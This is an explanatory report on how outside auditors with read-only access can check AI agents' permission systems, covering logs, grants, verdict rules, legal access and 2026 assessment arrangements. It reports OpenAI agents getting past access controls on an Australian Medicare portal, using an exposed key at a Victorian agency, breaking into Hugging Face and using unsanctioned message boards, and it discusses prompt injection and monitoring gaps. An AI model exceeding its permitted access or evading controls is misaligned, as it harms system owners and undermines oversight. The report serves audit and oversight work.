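# Auditing AI agent permission systems with read-only access

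## AI agents, their permission systems and outside audits

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the model's output can send an email, change a file or query a database. A permission system is the set of policies, credentials, approvals and software that decides which of those actions take effect and enforces the decision. The agent's operator, the organisation that runs it, may tell customers or regulators, for example, that a person approves every outgoing payment or that the agent cannot open files outside its project. An outside auditor checks such claims. An auditor with read-only access may inspect policies, records, code and settings, but may not change them or send the live agent any input.

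How much an auditor with read-only access can verify depends largely on what the software logs while the agent works and on who controls the logging.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, such as a recipient or a file. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the arguments, that request is a tool call. The harness passes it to a program that can carry it out, then adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The harness usually writes the log as well, so much of the evidence for an audit comes from part of the system being audited.

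*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, such as looking up a record or paying an invoice. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

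Ordinary business software ties a permission to a logged-in user and a particular record or transaction. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the person who requests the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. The service receives a valid credential but may be unable to tell whether the person who requested the task was entitled to the operation. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Agents make the problem worse because the results of tool calls go back into the model, so an email the agent reads can contain instructions that steer its next call. This attack is known as prompt injection.

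It helps to distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the rules allow that party to make that request for that task. An agent can have a valid login and still lack the authority to send a particular email.

### One tool call, from request to log entry

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a small teaching example, using records constructed without running an agent. In the example, a firm's document agent may read one folder, summarise its contents and email documents. The firm's policy P-7 allows a file to leave the firm by email only if a signed-in person has already approved that recipient and that file.

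The approval is a grant, a permission recorded by a service that the agent does not control. Here, an authorization server issues each grant as a signed token. The grant identifies the file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. All external mail passes through a gateway, which computes the hash of every attachment and logs the delivery.

On 4 March 2026, the agent sends an email that Zhao and colleagues label tx-19. The times and identifiers below are theirs, but the sequence applies to permission systems in general.

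1. **Request.** The model emits a call to the email tool, with a recipient and an attachment as arguments.
2. **Policy lookup.** The decision point, the component that answers whether a call is allowed, finds the rule that applies. The address is external and the email has an attachment, so version 3 of P-7 governs the call.
3. **Grant.** P-7 requires a grant that covers this recipient and this hash. Access to the mail system is not enough, and a grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf would not count.
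4. **Human approval.** Someone signed in as the user "alvarez" approves grant g-5531. The authorization server logs the approval at 10:02:11.
5. **Decision.** The recipient and hash match the grant, and the grant is still valid, so the decision point allows the call. Without a match it would refuse, or ask for approval.
6. **Enforcement.** The enforcement point, the component that can actually stop a call, lets this one through. The gateway logs delivery at 10:02:15.
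7. **Log entry.** The agent's log holds an entry for the call, timed at 10:02:14, with the tool, the arguments and the number of the grant.

Real systems rearrange these steps. P-7 allows one grant to list several documents for one recipient, so that a person approves the batch once. A designer could also grant permission only once, by giving the agent a broad credential when it starts work. Surapani and colleagues argue against this and favor complete mediation, an old security principle under which the system checks every attempted access at the moment of use. The location of the check also matters, because an enforcement point inside the harness cannot stop a call that reaches the mail system by another route. In the example, the gateway delivers mail without checking for a grant, and Zhao and colleagues recommend adding that check.

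Two days after tx-19, the agent emails a file to an outside press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under alvarez's account but no grant number, and the authorization server's log holds no grant that covers the email. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, which shows only that an event occurred under somebody's account. An auditor who read only the agent's log might still accept it as the approval that the firm promised. A grant would be different evidence because it comes from a separate system and specifies the recipient and the file.

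The example therefore has three logs, each written by a different system: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the gateway's log of deliveries. An auditor can compare them to check whether they support or contradict a claim about the agent. If a necessary log is missing, the auditor cannot decide either way.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Even a skilled auditor cannot establish what happened if the authorization server kept no log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. The goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its policy and who or what was responsible for any violation. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing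 events from that evidence, checking them against the policy and assigning responsibility.

They give the example of an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. In most deployed systems, they write, nobody could say with confidence what happened, whether it broke the policy, or who was responsible. They conclude that no agent system can be accountable unless it can be audited.

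The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the paper's definition of accountability already includes the ability to determine compliance. A legislature could make operators pay for whatever their agents damage even without a usable log, but a log makes it possible to distinguish an operator whose controls worked from one that was merely lucky. The added delay seems small. In the paper's feasibility tests, checking each call before execution and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

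Auditing differs from live monitoring and from testing a model before release, though all three may use some of the same material. A monitor follows the agent while it runs and can block a call, which no later audit can do, but it covers only the software it watches. Testing before release uses trial tasks to estimate how a model will behave, but the model may later run with credentials and policies that the testers never saw. An audit can combine records from several systems, as in the email example. It cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured, as Nian and colleagues note, so its quality depends on logging decisions made months earlier.

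### Three questions for the auditor

An auditor of a permission system needs to find out what the agent could do, what it did, and whether the controls worked.

An agent's configuration is evidence of what the agent could do. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the list of tools lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. An auditor can establish this without opening any email. But a configuration doesn't record what was sent, so to find out what the agent sent in March, the auditor needs records of the run, preferably including some that the harness did not write.

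It is harder to tell whether the controls worked. Suppose that every external email in March has a matching grant. The delivered emails would look the same whether the enforcement point stopped a dozen attempts to send files without a grant, or was broken all month without anyone noticing while the agent made no such attempts.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

All three questions came up when an OpenAI agent, with no outside auditor in place, opened non-public files on a server of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally for training and evaluation, not for a customer under a policy like P-7. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company's models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

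The model was experimental, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products, according to the company statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports at length. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. At around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, the agent failed to get at non-public data of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and got in. (Accounts that date the access to 18 June are consistent with this, since it was still the 18th in the United States.)

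Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregate statistics and no individual medical histories or claims, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Patients appear not to have been harmed, but the case revealed problems with who could get what information.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity only because it reviewed old runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an incident that outside researchers examined on terms OpenAI set. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message the following afternoon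 during a daily inbox check. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

The agent could reach live government servers from a training run. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). To establish what the agent could do at the time, an auditor would therefore need the settings in force on 19 June rather than the current ones.

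OpenAI gave two differing accounts of what the agent did. In its email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, the company described a way to make the server carry out instructions through its public interface without an account or password, and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later public statement, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. The company may have learned more in the meantime or used the word "credentials" in two senses, but the two texts alone do not show which. The logs of the run might settle the question. So might the server's own logs, which would be independent because neither the agent nor its harness controls them. But Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion in June, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government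 systems had missed it.

OpenAI said that attempts to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare were unsuccessful, but an agent did get past the controls on the Medicare portal. "The AI agent found a way around those blocks", Albanese told reporters. At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. The company's statement does not settle how much of the information there should have been accessible, which depends on the access policies of the state's health information agency. An auditor would need those policies to judge whether the agents exceeded their permitted access.

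OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia plans to set up a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. That requirement should shorten delays like the 83 days between the access and OpenAI's first email. A notice is still the company's own summary of its logs, though OpenAI's email did offer Services Australia "supporting evidence". Checking the summary would require reading that evidence and knowing who wrote it.

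## What read-only access lets an auditor see, and on what terms

OpenAI offered Services Australia evidence to support its account of the Medicare access. The usefulness of such evidence depends partly on who chooses it. An auditor who receives files selected by the company learns less than one who can search the company's logs, although both have read-only access.

### What counts as reading

An operation counts as reading if it leaves the policies, credentials and records under audit unchanged, and if the agent receives nothing that it would not have received anyway. The definition of read-only access needs an exception for traces of the auditor's own reading, because a well-run system records who opens its logs, so opening one log adds a line to another. Without that exception, a ban on changing anything would rule out most reading.

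Software vendors define read-only access differently, and their labels can mislead an auditor. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, controls access through roles, which list permitted operations, and role bindings, which give a role to a user or a program. Its documentation describes the built-in "view" role as read-only access to most objects in a namespace, a separate area within the system. Someone with this role cannot see roles or role bindings. An auditor who asks for read-only access and gets "view" can learn a lot about the software running there but not who gave it which permissions, which is what the auditor came to find out. The operator can fix this by creating a custom role that also allows reading roles and role bindings.

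The view role also leaves out Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and access tokens. According to the documentation, anyone who can read a namespace's Secrets can obtain the credentials of its service accounts, the identities under which programs run, and then act as any of them. An auditor could use those credentials to make changes despite having only read access. The definition must therefore also bar the auditor from receiving anything that works as a credential. The auditor usually needs to know only that a credential exists, who holds it, what it permits and when it expires.

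Kubernetes also has a harmless query that requires a write permission. A client can ask whether a given user or program may perform an operation, such as whether the agent's account may delete objects in a namespace. The client submits a short form called a SubjectAccessReview, and Kubernetes returns the answer without storing the form. The interface treats the submission as the creation of an object, so an auditor with only the rights to get, list and watch objects cannot make the query. It still counts as reading, because it changes no policy, sends the agent nothing and reveals no credential. The operator can allow it by granting the "create" right for this one type of object. A right to create objects of any type would also let the auditor start new programs.

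The policy simulator from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, also counts as read-only. It works out whether a set of policies would allow an action, without making the request. A user can edit a policy inside the simulator, but the edit affects only the simulated result. AWS cautions that results can differ from the live environment, which is a reason to interpret them carefully but doesn't change whether running the simulator is read-only.

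Any user can type "Which folders can you open?" into the live agent's chat window without administrative rights, but an auditor who does so isn't only reading, because the question might change a good deal. The agent may call tools to answer, and if it keeps a memory between sessions, the exchange may influence what it does later. The access review, by contrast, requires a right to create but changes nothing, so the name of a permission is a poor guide to whether an action is read-only.

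### Exports, live stores, code and simulators

Auditors who meet this definition can still be in very different positions. Suppose an auditor wants to check that no file left the firm by email in March unless a person had approved it, as policy P-7 promises in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

The least the firm can offer is an export. Someone on its staff queries the logs and hands over a spreadsheet, and the auditor has to trust that this person queried the right system for the whole month and left nothing out. Even an honest employee can leave out records by mistake. If the query selects only the calls that the decision point allowed, the spreadsheet contains no refusals, and the auditor cannot tell whether the control ever stopped anything. Seeing the text of the query helps, but the auditor still has to trust that the firm ran exactly that query.

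Operators also trim exports to protect privacy, which is a legitimate reason. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) measured how trimming can affect an audit by simulating audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor received aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Cutting down or anonymising the individual records could sharply increase the auditor's errors, even though the auditor only had to compare the model's results between demographic groups, which is among the simplest tasks in the field.

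Privacy techniques would probably do more damage to an audit of permissions. Differential privacy, one of the techniques that Zaccour and colleagues discuss, adds random noise to statistics and works best where adding or removing one record hardly alters the result. But the auditor is looking for single records, such as one email sent without a grant, and the noise could hide them. Replacing each recipient's address with a code would do less damage, provided that the same address gets the same code in the agent's log, the log of grants and the gateway's log. Otherwise the auditor can't match a delivery with its approval.

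An auditor with an account on the policy and log stores can write their own queries and no longer has to trust the firm's selection of records. They can also follow an odd entry in the agent's log to the authorization server's log for the same minute, without sending the firm a request and waiting a week. The auditor still has to trust the contents, since the harness may have failed to log a call or an administrator may have deleted one. The firm's administrators also decide what the auditor's account can see, and a search that leaves out hidden entries without warning looks the same as a complete one, so a sensible auditor starts by checking the account's permissions.

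Source code and deployment settings help an auditor predict how the system would handle calls that nobody has made yet. An auditor who reads the firm's gateway code could find that it delivers mail without checking for a grant, even if every email in March happened to have one. But the auditor has to trust that the code on file is the code that ran. The firm may have deployed an older version, or an administrator may have overridden a setting when the program started.

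Simulators and access reviews help with a different difficulty, which is that an agent's effective permissions usually come from several policies at once. Combining a dozen policies by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. An auditor who leaves it to a simulator has to trust that it applies the same rules as the live decision point, and has to ask the question properly. If an AWS policy depends on the time of day or the network address, for instance, the auditor must supply these. The date matters as well. A Kubernetes access review covers only the permissions in force when the auditor asks, whereas AWS's simulator also accepts the text of a policy as input, so an auditor who has the March version can ask about March. (How far such answers can replace a live test is a separate matter.)

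None of these forms of access is simply better than the others. A firm that opens its simulator to the auditor but provides its logs only as exports gives good evidence of what the agent could do but weak evidence of what it did.

### How reading compares with other access to AI systems

Most of the literature on access for AI audits is about the model rather than the permission system around it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access into several kinds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations an input produces inside it, and also fine-tune the model, or train it further. Grey-box access lies in between and may include the probabilities from which the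 model picks its next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

Read-only access to a permission system is a kind of outside-the-box access, not a weaker form of white-box access. In Casper and colleagues' summary of the techniques each kind of access permits, an auditor with only outside-the-box access can study source code and methods but, unlike one with black-box access, cannot run a set of test questions or try an attack by hand. A read-only auditor may therefore know every rule and every logged call but be unable to question the agent.

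Casper and colleagues would not consider read-only access sufficient. They argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. They value outside information partly because it helps auditors design better tests, but a read-only auditor cannot run those tests on the live agent.

Companies have sometimes preferred that auditors test a system rather than read its code. While lobbying over the draft of the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat plausible for performance, since an image classifier's error rate is easier to measure than to work out from code, but much less plausible for permissions. A thousand test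 prompts may never trigger an exception that lets one email domain bypass approval, even though the exception may be a single line in a settings file.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, worked under the query-based arrangement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), in June OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version through a programming interface, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a problem), a guide to setting up the harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR could give the model any task it liked, but on the questionnaire's subjects it had the company's answers. METR disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

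### Reasons to refuse write access, and objections to them

An operator might offer an auditor write access, and the auditor might want it. The four common reasons to refuse it vary in strength.

One reason to limit auditors to read-only access is to protect their independence. An auditor who repairs a faulty rule in March and reviews the rules in April is reviewing their own work, which financial auditors try hard to avoid. One objection is that testing a control is different from running it. An auditor who sends one email without a grant, to test whether the gateway blocks it, takes on no responsibility for the gateway's design. Write access may also be a minor threat to independence compared with others. The outside assessments of 2026 described below consisted largely of reading, but critics still attacked their independence because the company had a say in the scope, the interviews and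 the redactions.

Protecting the live system is a stronger reason for limiting auditors to read-only access. An agent that handles real mail and money can do damage when a test goes wrong, and nobody can fully predict how it will respond to an unusual prompt. But companies hire security testers to attack live systems within agreed limits, and testing on a copy of the system with invented accounts would remove most of the danger. Safety is therefore a good reason to deny auditors unrestricted write access to the live system, but not to rule out all testing.

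If the auditor can write to the log store, the operator can blame the auditor for any awkward entry, and the auditor may struggle to prove otherwise. Read-only access avoids this problem, but logs expire on a schedule, and an auditor who can only read them cannot stop their deletion. The operator can deal with this without granting write access by suspending deletion before the audit begins and giving the auditor a copy of the log with its hash, so that either side can later show what the log contained on that day.

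Finally, an attacker might steal the auditor's login. With write access, the thief could approve grants or switch off checks. Read-only access prevents the thief from doing this directly, but the thief could still read the agent's logs, which can contain customers' documents and sometimes working keys, like the one that OpenAI's agents used in Victoria. The operator therefore still has to keep credentials out of what the auditor reads.

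### What outsiders could read in 2026

AI developers gave outsiders more access in 2026 than in earlier years, and the terms are unusually well documented. These arrangements show what a company agrees to when outsiders ask to read its records, though none was an audit of a permission system in the sense of checking every action against a written policy.

The best-known case followed July's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would assess how the models had behaved and publish the terms and scope of their work. Three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the investigators' opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice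 to review more data and run more experiments because the earlier datasets had limitations, according to a passage that readers quote in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the material consisted mainly of about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw chain of thought, along with conversations with staff. Ryan Greenblatt, the team's member from Redwood, calls the access "an excellent precedent", and companies had seldom shared records of this kind with outsiders before. But OpenAI selected the material, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July. That scope excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message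 boards during training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The team could study what the agents did, but its mandate did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication, and its task did not include confirming that report's claims. The team also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

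The investigators were also limited by time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" and that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong or missed important details. One commenter on LessWrong cites the report's estimate that the analysis took about $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI paid for. An auditor who receives a month of agent transcripts will face the same difficulty, and access to records is of little use without the time or tools to read them.

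During that investigation, METR and Redwood also ran a less publicised pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each group sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. This was much closer to direct reading than the Hugging Face investigation had been. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting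 its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

The pilot's deeper access came with tighter control over publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. This is a serious restriction, because readers cannot tell a minor omission from the removal of the main finding unless they are told whether anything important was removed. For the Hugging Face investigation, the team could state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where its post noted otherwise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement.

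In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code, training data, documentation, access to monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on the evaluation.

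The individual agreements are narrower than that list. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research group Transluce says it will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says this looks like contract work.

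Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, has the most detailed public terms. It is sending a team of six for four months. One claim it will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. Of the November projects, this is the closest to an audit of past actions. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak with. It may also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

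Under Apollo's terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in an interview unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Direct access to records therefore matters. If an engineer tells the team that a control was off for a week in May, for example, a log that Apollo could read for itself might let it establish this without OpenAI's attestation.

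Critics found the agreements well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That could be a gap in a permissions audit, because colleagues may well agree on an exception to a rule in a chat and never write it into the policy. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with staff who are not on the approved list. Thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but says none of them addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor of a permission system asks the same question about a single set of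 rules.

Anthropic has promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Its first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that developers give it access and free use of their models. Of the assessors in this group, Accenture may well end up with both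 the broadest read access and the closest commercial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

### Who has a legal right to the records

These assessors read what the company had agreed to show them. If a company had refused to show them a log, they could not have gone to a regulator or a court over that refusal alone. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies promised in September to accept independent outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor cannot use it to force a company to keep that promise.

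The European Union's AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. A system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For an agent, this is usually the operator.

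The six-month minimum is short for an audit. A company bound only by that minimum could delete the entry for tx-19, the email of 4 March, in early September. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under the company's control. If an outside service holds the only record of deliveries, neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) requires the service to keep it.

Under the Act, the right to read belongs to public authorities. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. Article 21 lets a national authority request the automatic logs from the provider. Article 74 also lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have either exhausted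 checks on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Leaving the code until last is awkward when auditing a permission system, because the documentation may describe an approval step without revealing that another route to the mail system avoids it.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices. Until then, the authorities have few duties to enforce for high-risk systems. Even afterwards, many agents will not count as high-risk, probably including the document agent that emails files to an outside lawyer.

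American authorities can use general legal powers that are not specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of the large AI developers, can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over what he describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If a lawsuit gets far enough, it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Authorities can use these powers to obtain material that no assessor saw in 2026, possibly including internal messages. But the powers are slow to use and usually require a suspected violation, so they are of little use for routine checks, such as whether last month's payments had approval.

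Private auditors generally have none of these powers. The exception is in the EU, where private assessors called notified bodies certify some high-risk systems before sale and have statutory access to data and, as a last resort, to the model. But their task is to certify a system, not to reconstruct an agent's past actions. For everyone else, the right to read comes from a contract with the operator, or from a customer's contract that requires the operator to admit an auditor. Zaccour and colleagues observe that, without legal standards, organisations grant access mainly on their own terms and can offer poor data while claiming to be transparent.

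Customers are better off negotiating audit terms before the agent starts work, because an operator is more likely to agree while it is still trying to win their business than after an incident, such as an agent emailing the wrong file. A customer who wants a usable audit could ask for direct access to the policy and log stores, a retention period longer than the interval between audits, and the right to publish which records the operator withheld.

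## Stating a claim that records can settle

An auditor who can search every log still needs a precise claim to check, and "our agent follows policy" is too vague. The claim has no dates, and the firm may have changed the policy twice during the year, so an email that broke version 2 might have complied with version 3. It is also unclear whether the claim covers refused attempts or emails that a person sent from the agent's account. Two competent auditors could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions, and an operator who disliked the result could say that the claim had meant something else.

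### Four elements of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the decision rule, which sets out what evidence leads to which verdict

In the email example, the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email the agent sent to an external address with an attachment between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a prior grant for that recipient and file. The records for checking this are the logs from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway. The firm's identity team exports the log of grants, and its IT department exports the log of deliveries.

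The claim has to name which system wrote each record, because an approval in the authorization server's log is much better evidence than a confirmation written by the agent's own interface. The decision rule has to be set before anyone opens the logs. Otherwise, a firm that learns that one email was sent without a grant could argue for a rule that tolerates one exception.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, accepts one approval for a batch of documents and covers only one version of the policy. The rewritten claim could still be true if the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email. Zhao and colleagues' worksheet therefore records the original statement alongside the rewritten claim, and an audit report should include both. Otherwise, the firm could advertise the original statement by citing an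 audit of the narrower claim.

Some claims can't be settled from log fields alone. "Our agent is safe" doesn't state a policy to check. A rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information" is a policy, but no log field shows whether the agent followed it, so someone has to read the emails and judge what they reveal.

### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope met a stated policy, Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts.

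The records contradict the claim if they show that the agent took at least one in-scope action that violated the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The evidence supports the claim if it shows that the records include every in-scope action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

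Nian and colleagues had already used three outcomes for single actions: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, however many events the log holds. If the firm's logs left out the hashes of attachments, for instance, an auditor with a million entries could not show that a single email met P-7. To settle a claim about a whole month, the auditor must also know that no email is missing from the records.

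### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues consider the March claim under five states of evidence. Because the records are constructed, the case shows how the method works but not how often each situation arises.

An auditor who has only the configuration cannot tell whether the claim is true, because the list of tools and the approval step in the settings do not show what the agent sent in March.

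The auditor then receives all three logs and looks up tx-19, the email of 4 March. The logs show the same recipient and file, and alvarez approved the grant before the delivery, so this email met P-7. The auditor cannot settle the claim about March before matching every other delivery in the same way.

The email to the press address on 6 March, tx-23, contradicts the claim. The agent's own log shows that it sent the email, and the only sign of approval is a confirmation from the chat interface, which is not a grant. Under a draft internet standard on agent identity, too, such confirmations are not authorization by themselves. The verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period when someone could have issued the grant, which may start before March. The verdict doesn't establish what alvarez understood or intended.

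Another email, tx-31, also has no grant on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The agent's entry lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The verdict on this email is undecidable because the lost log may have contained the grant. Zhao and colleagues consider it an error to report a violation here, though the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure.

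In the last state, the agent's log has valid signatures and passes every check for alteration. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. No grant matches the extra email, so it looks like a second violation. But a person may have sent it from the same account, which would put it outside the claim. Or the agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. The email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. For tx-23, the agent's own log was enough to establish the sender.

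### What the auditor can prove

Zhao and colleagues also prove what any decision rule can and cannot conclude from records. Their model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its log but never invents them. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. The researchers assume that if an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

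Many histories of March may fit these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. A rule that always returns "undecidable" is sound but useless, so soundness is only a minimum standard.

The basic result is the same-records lemma. If two possible histories leave the auditor with identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. This is because the rule depends only on the records, so it gives the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true.

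A single exception can still contradict the claim. If the records include an action in scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, then "contradicted" is the correct verdict whatever else happened in March. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, and any grant that covered it would be in the log.

Support is harder to reach, and three corollaries of the lemma explain why.

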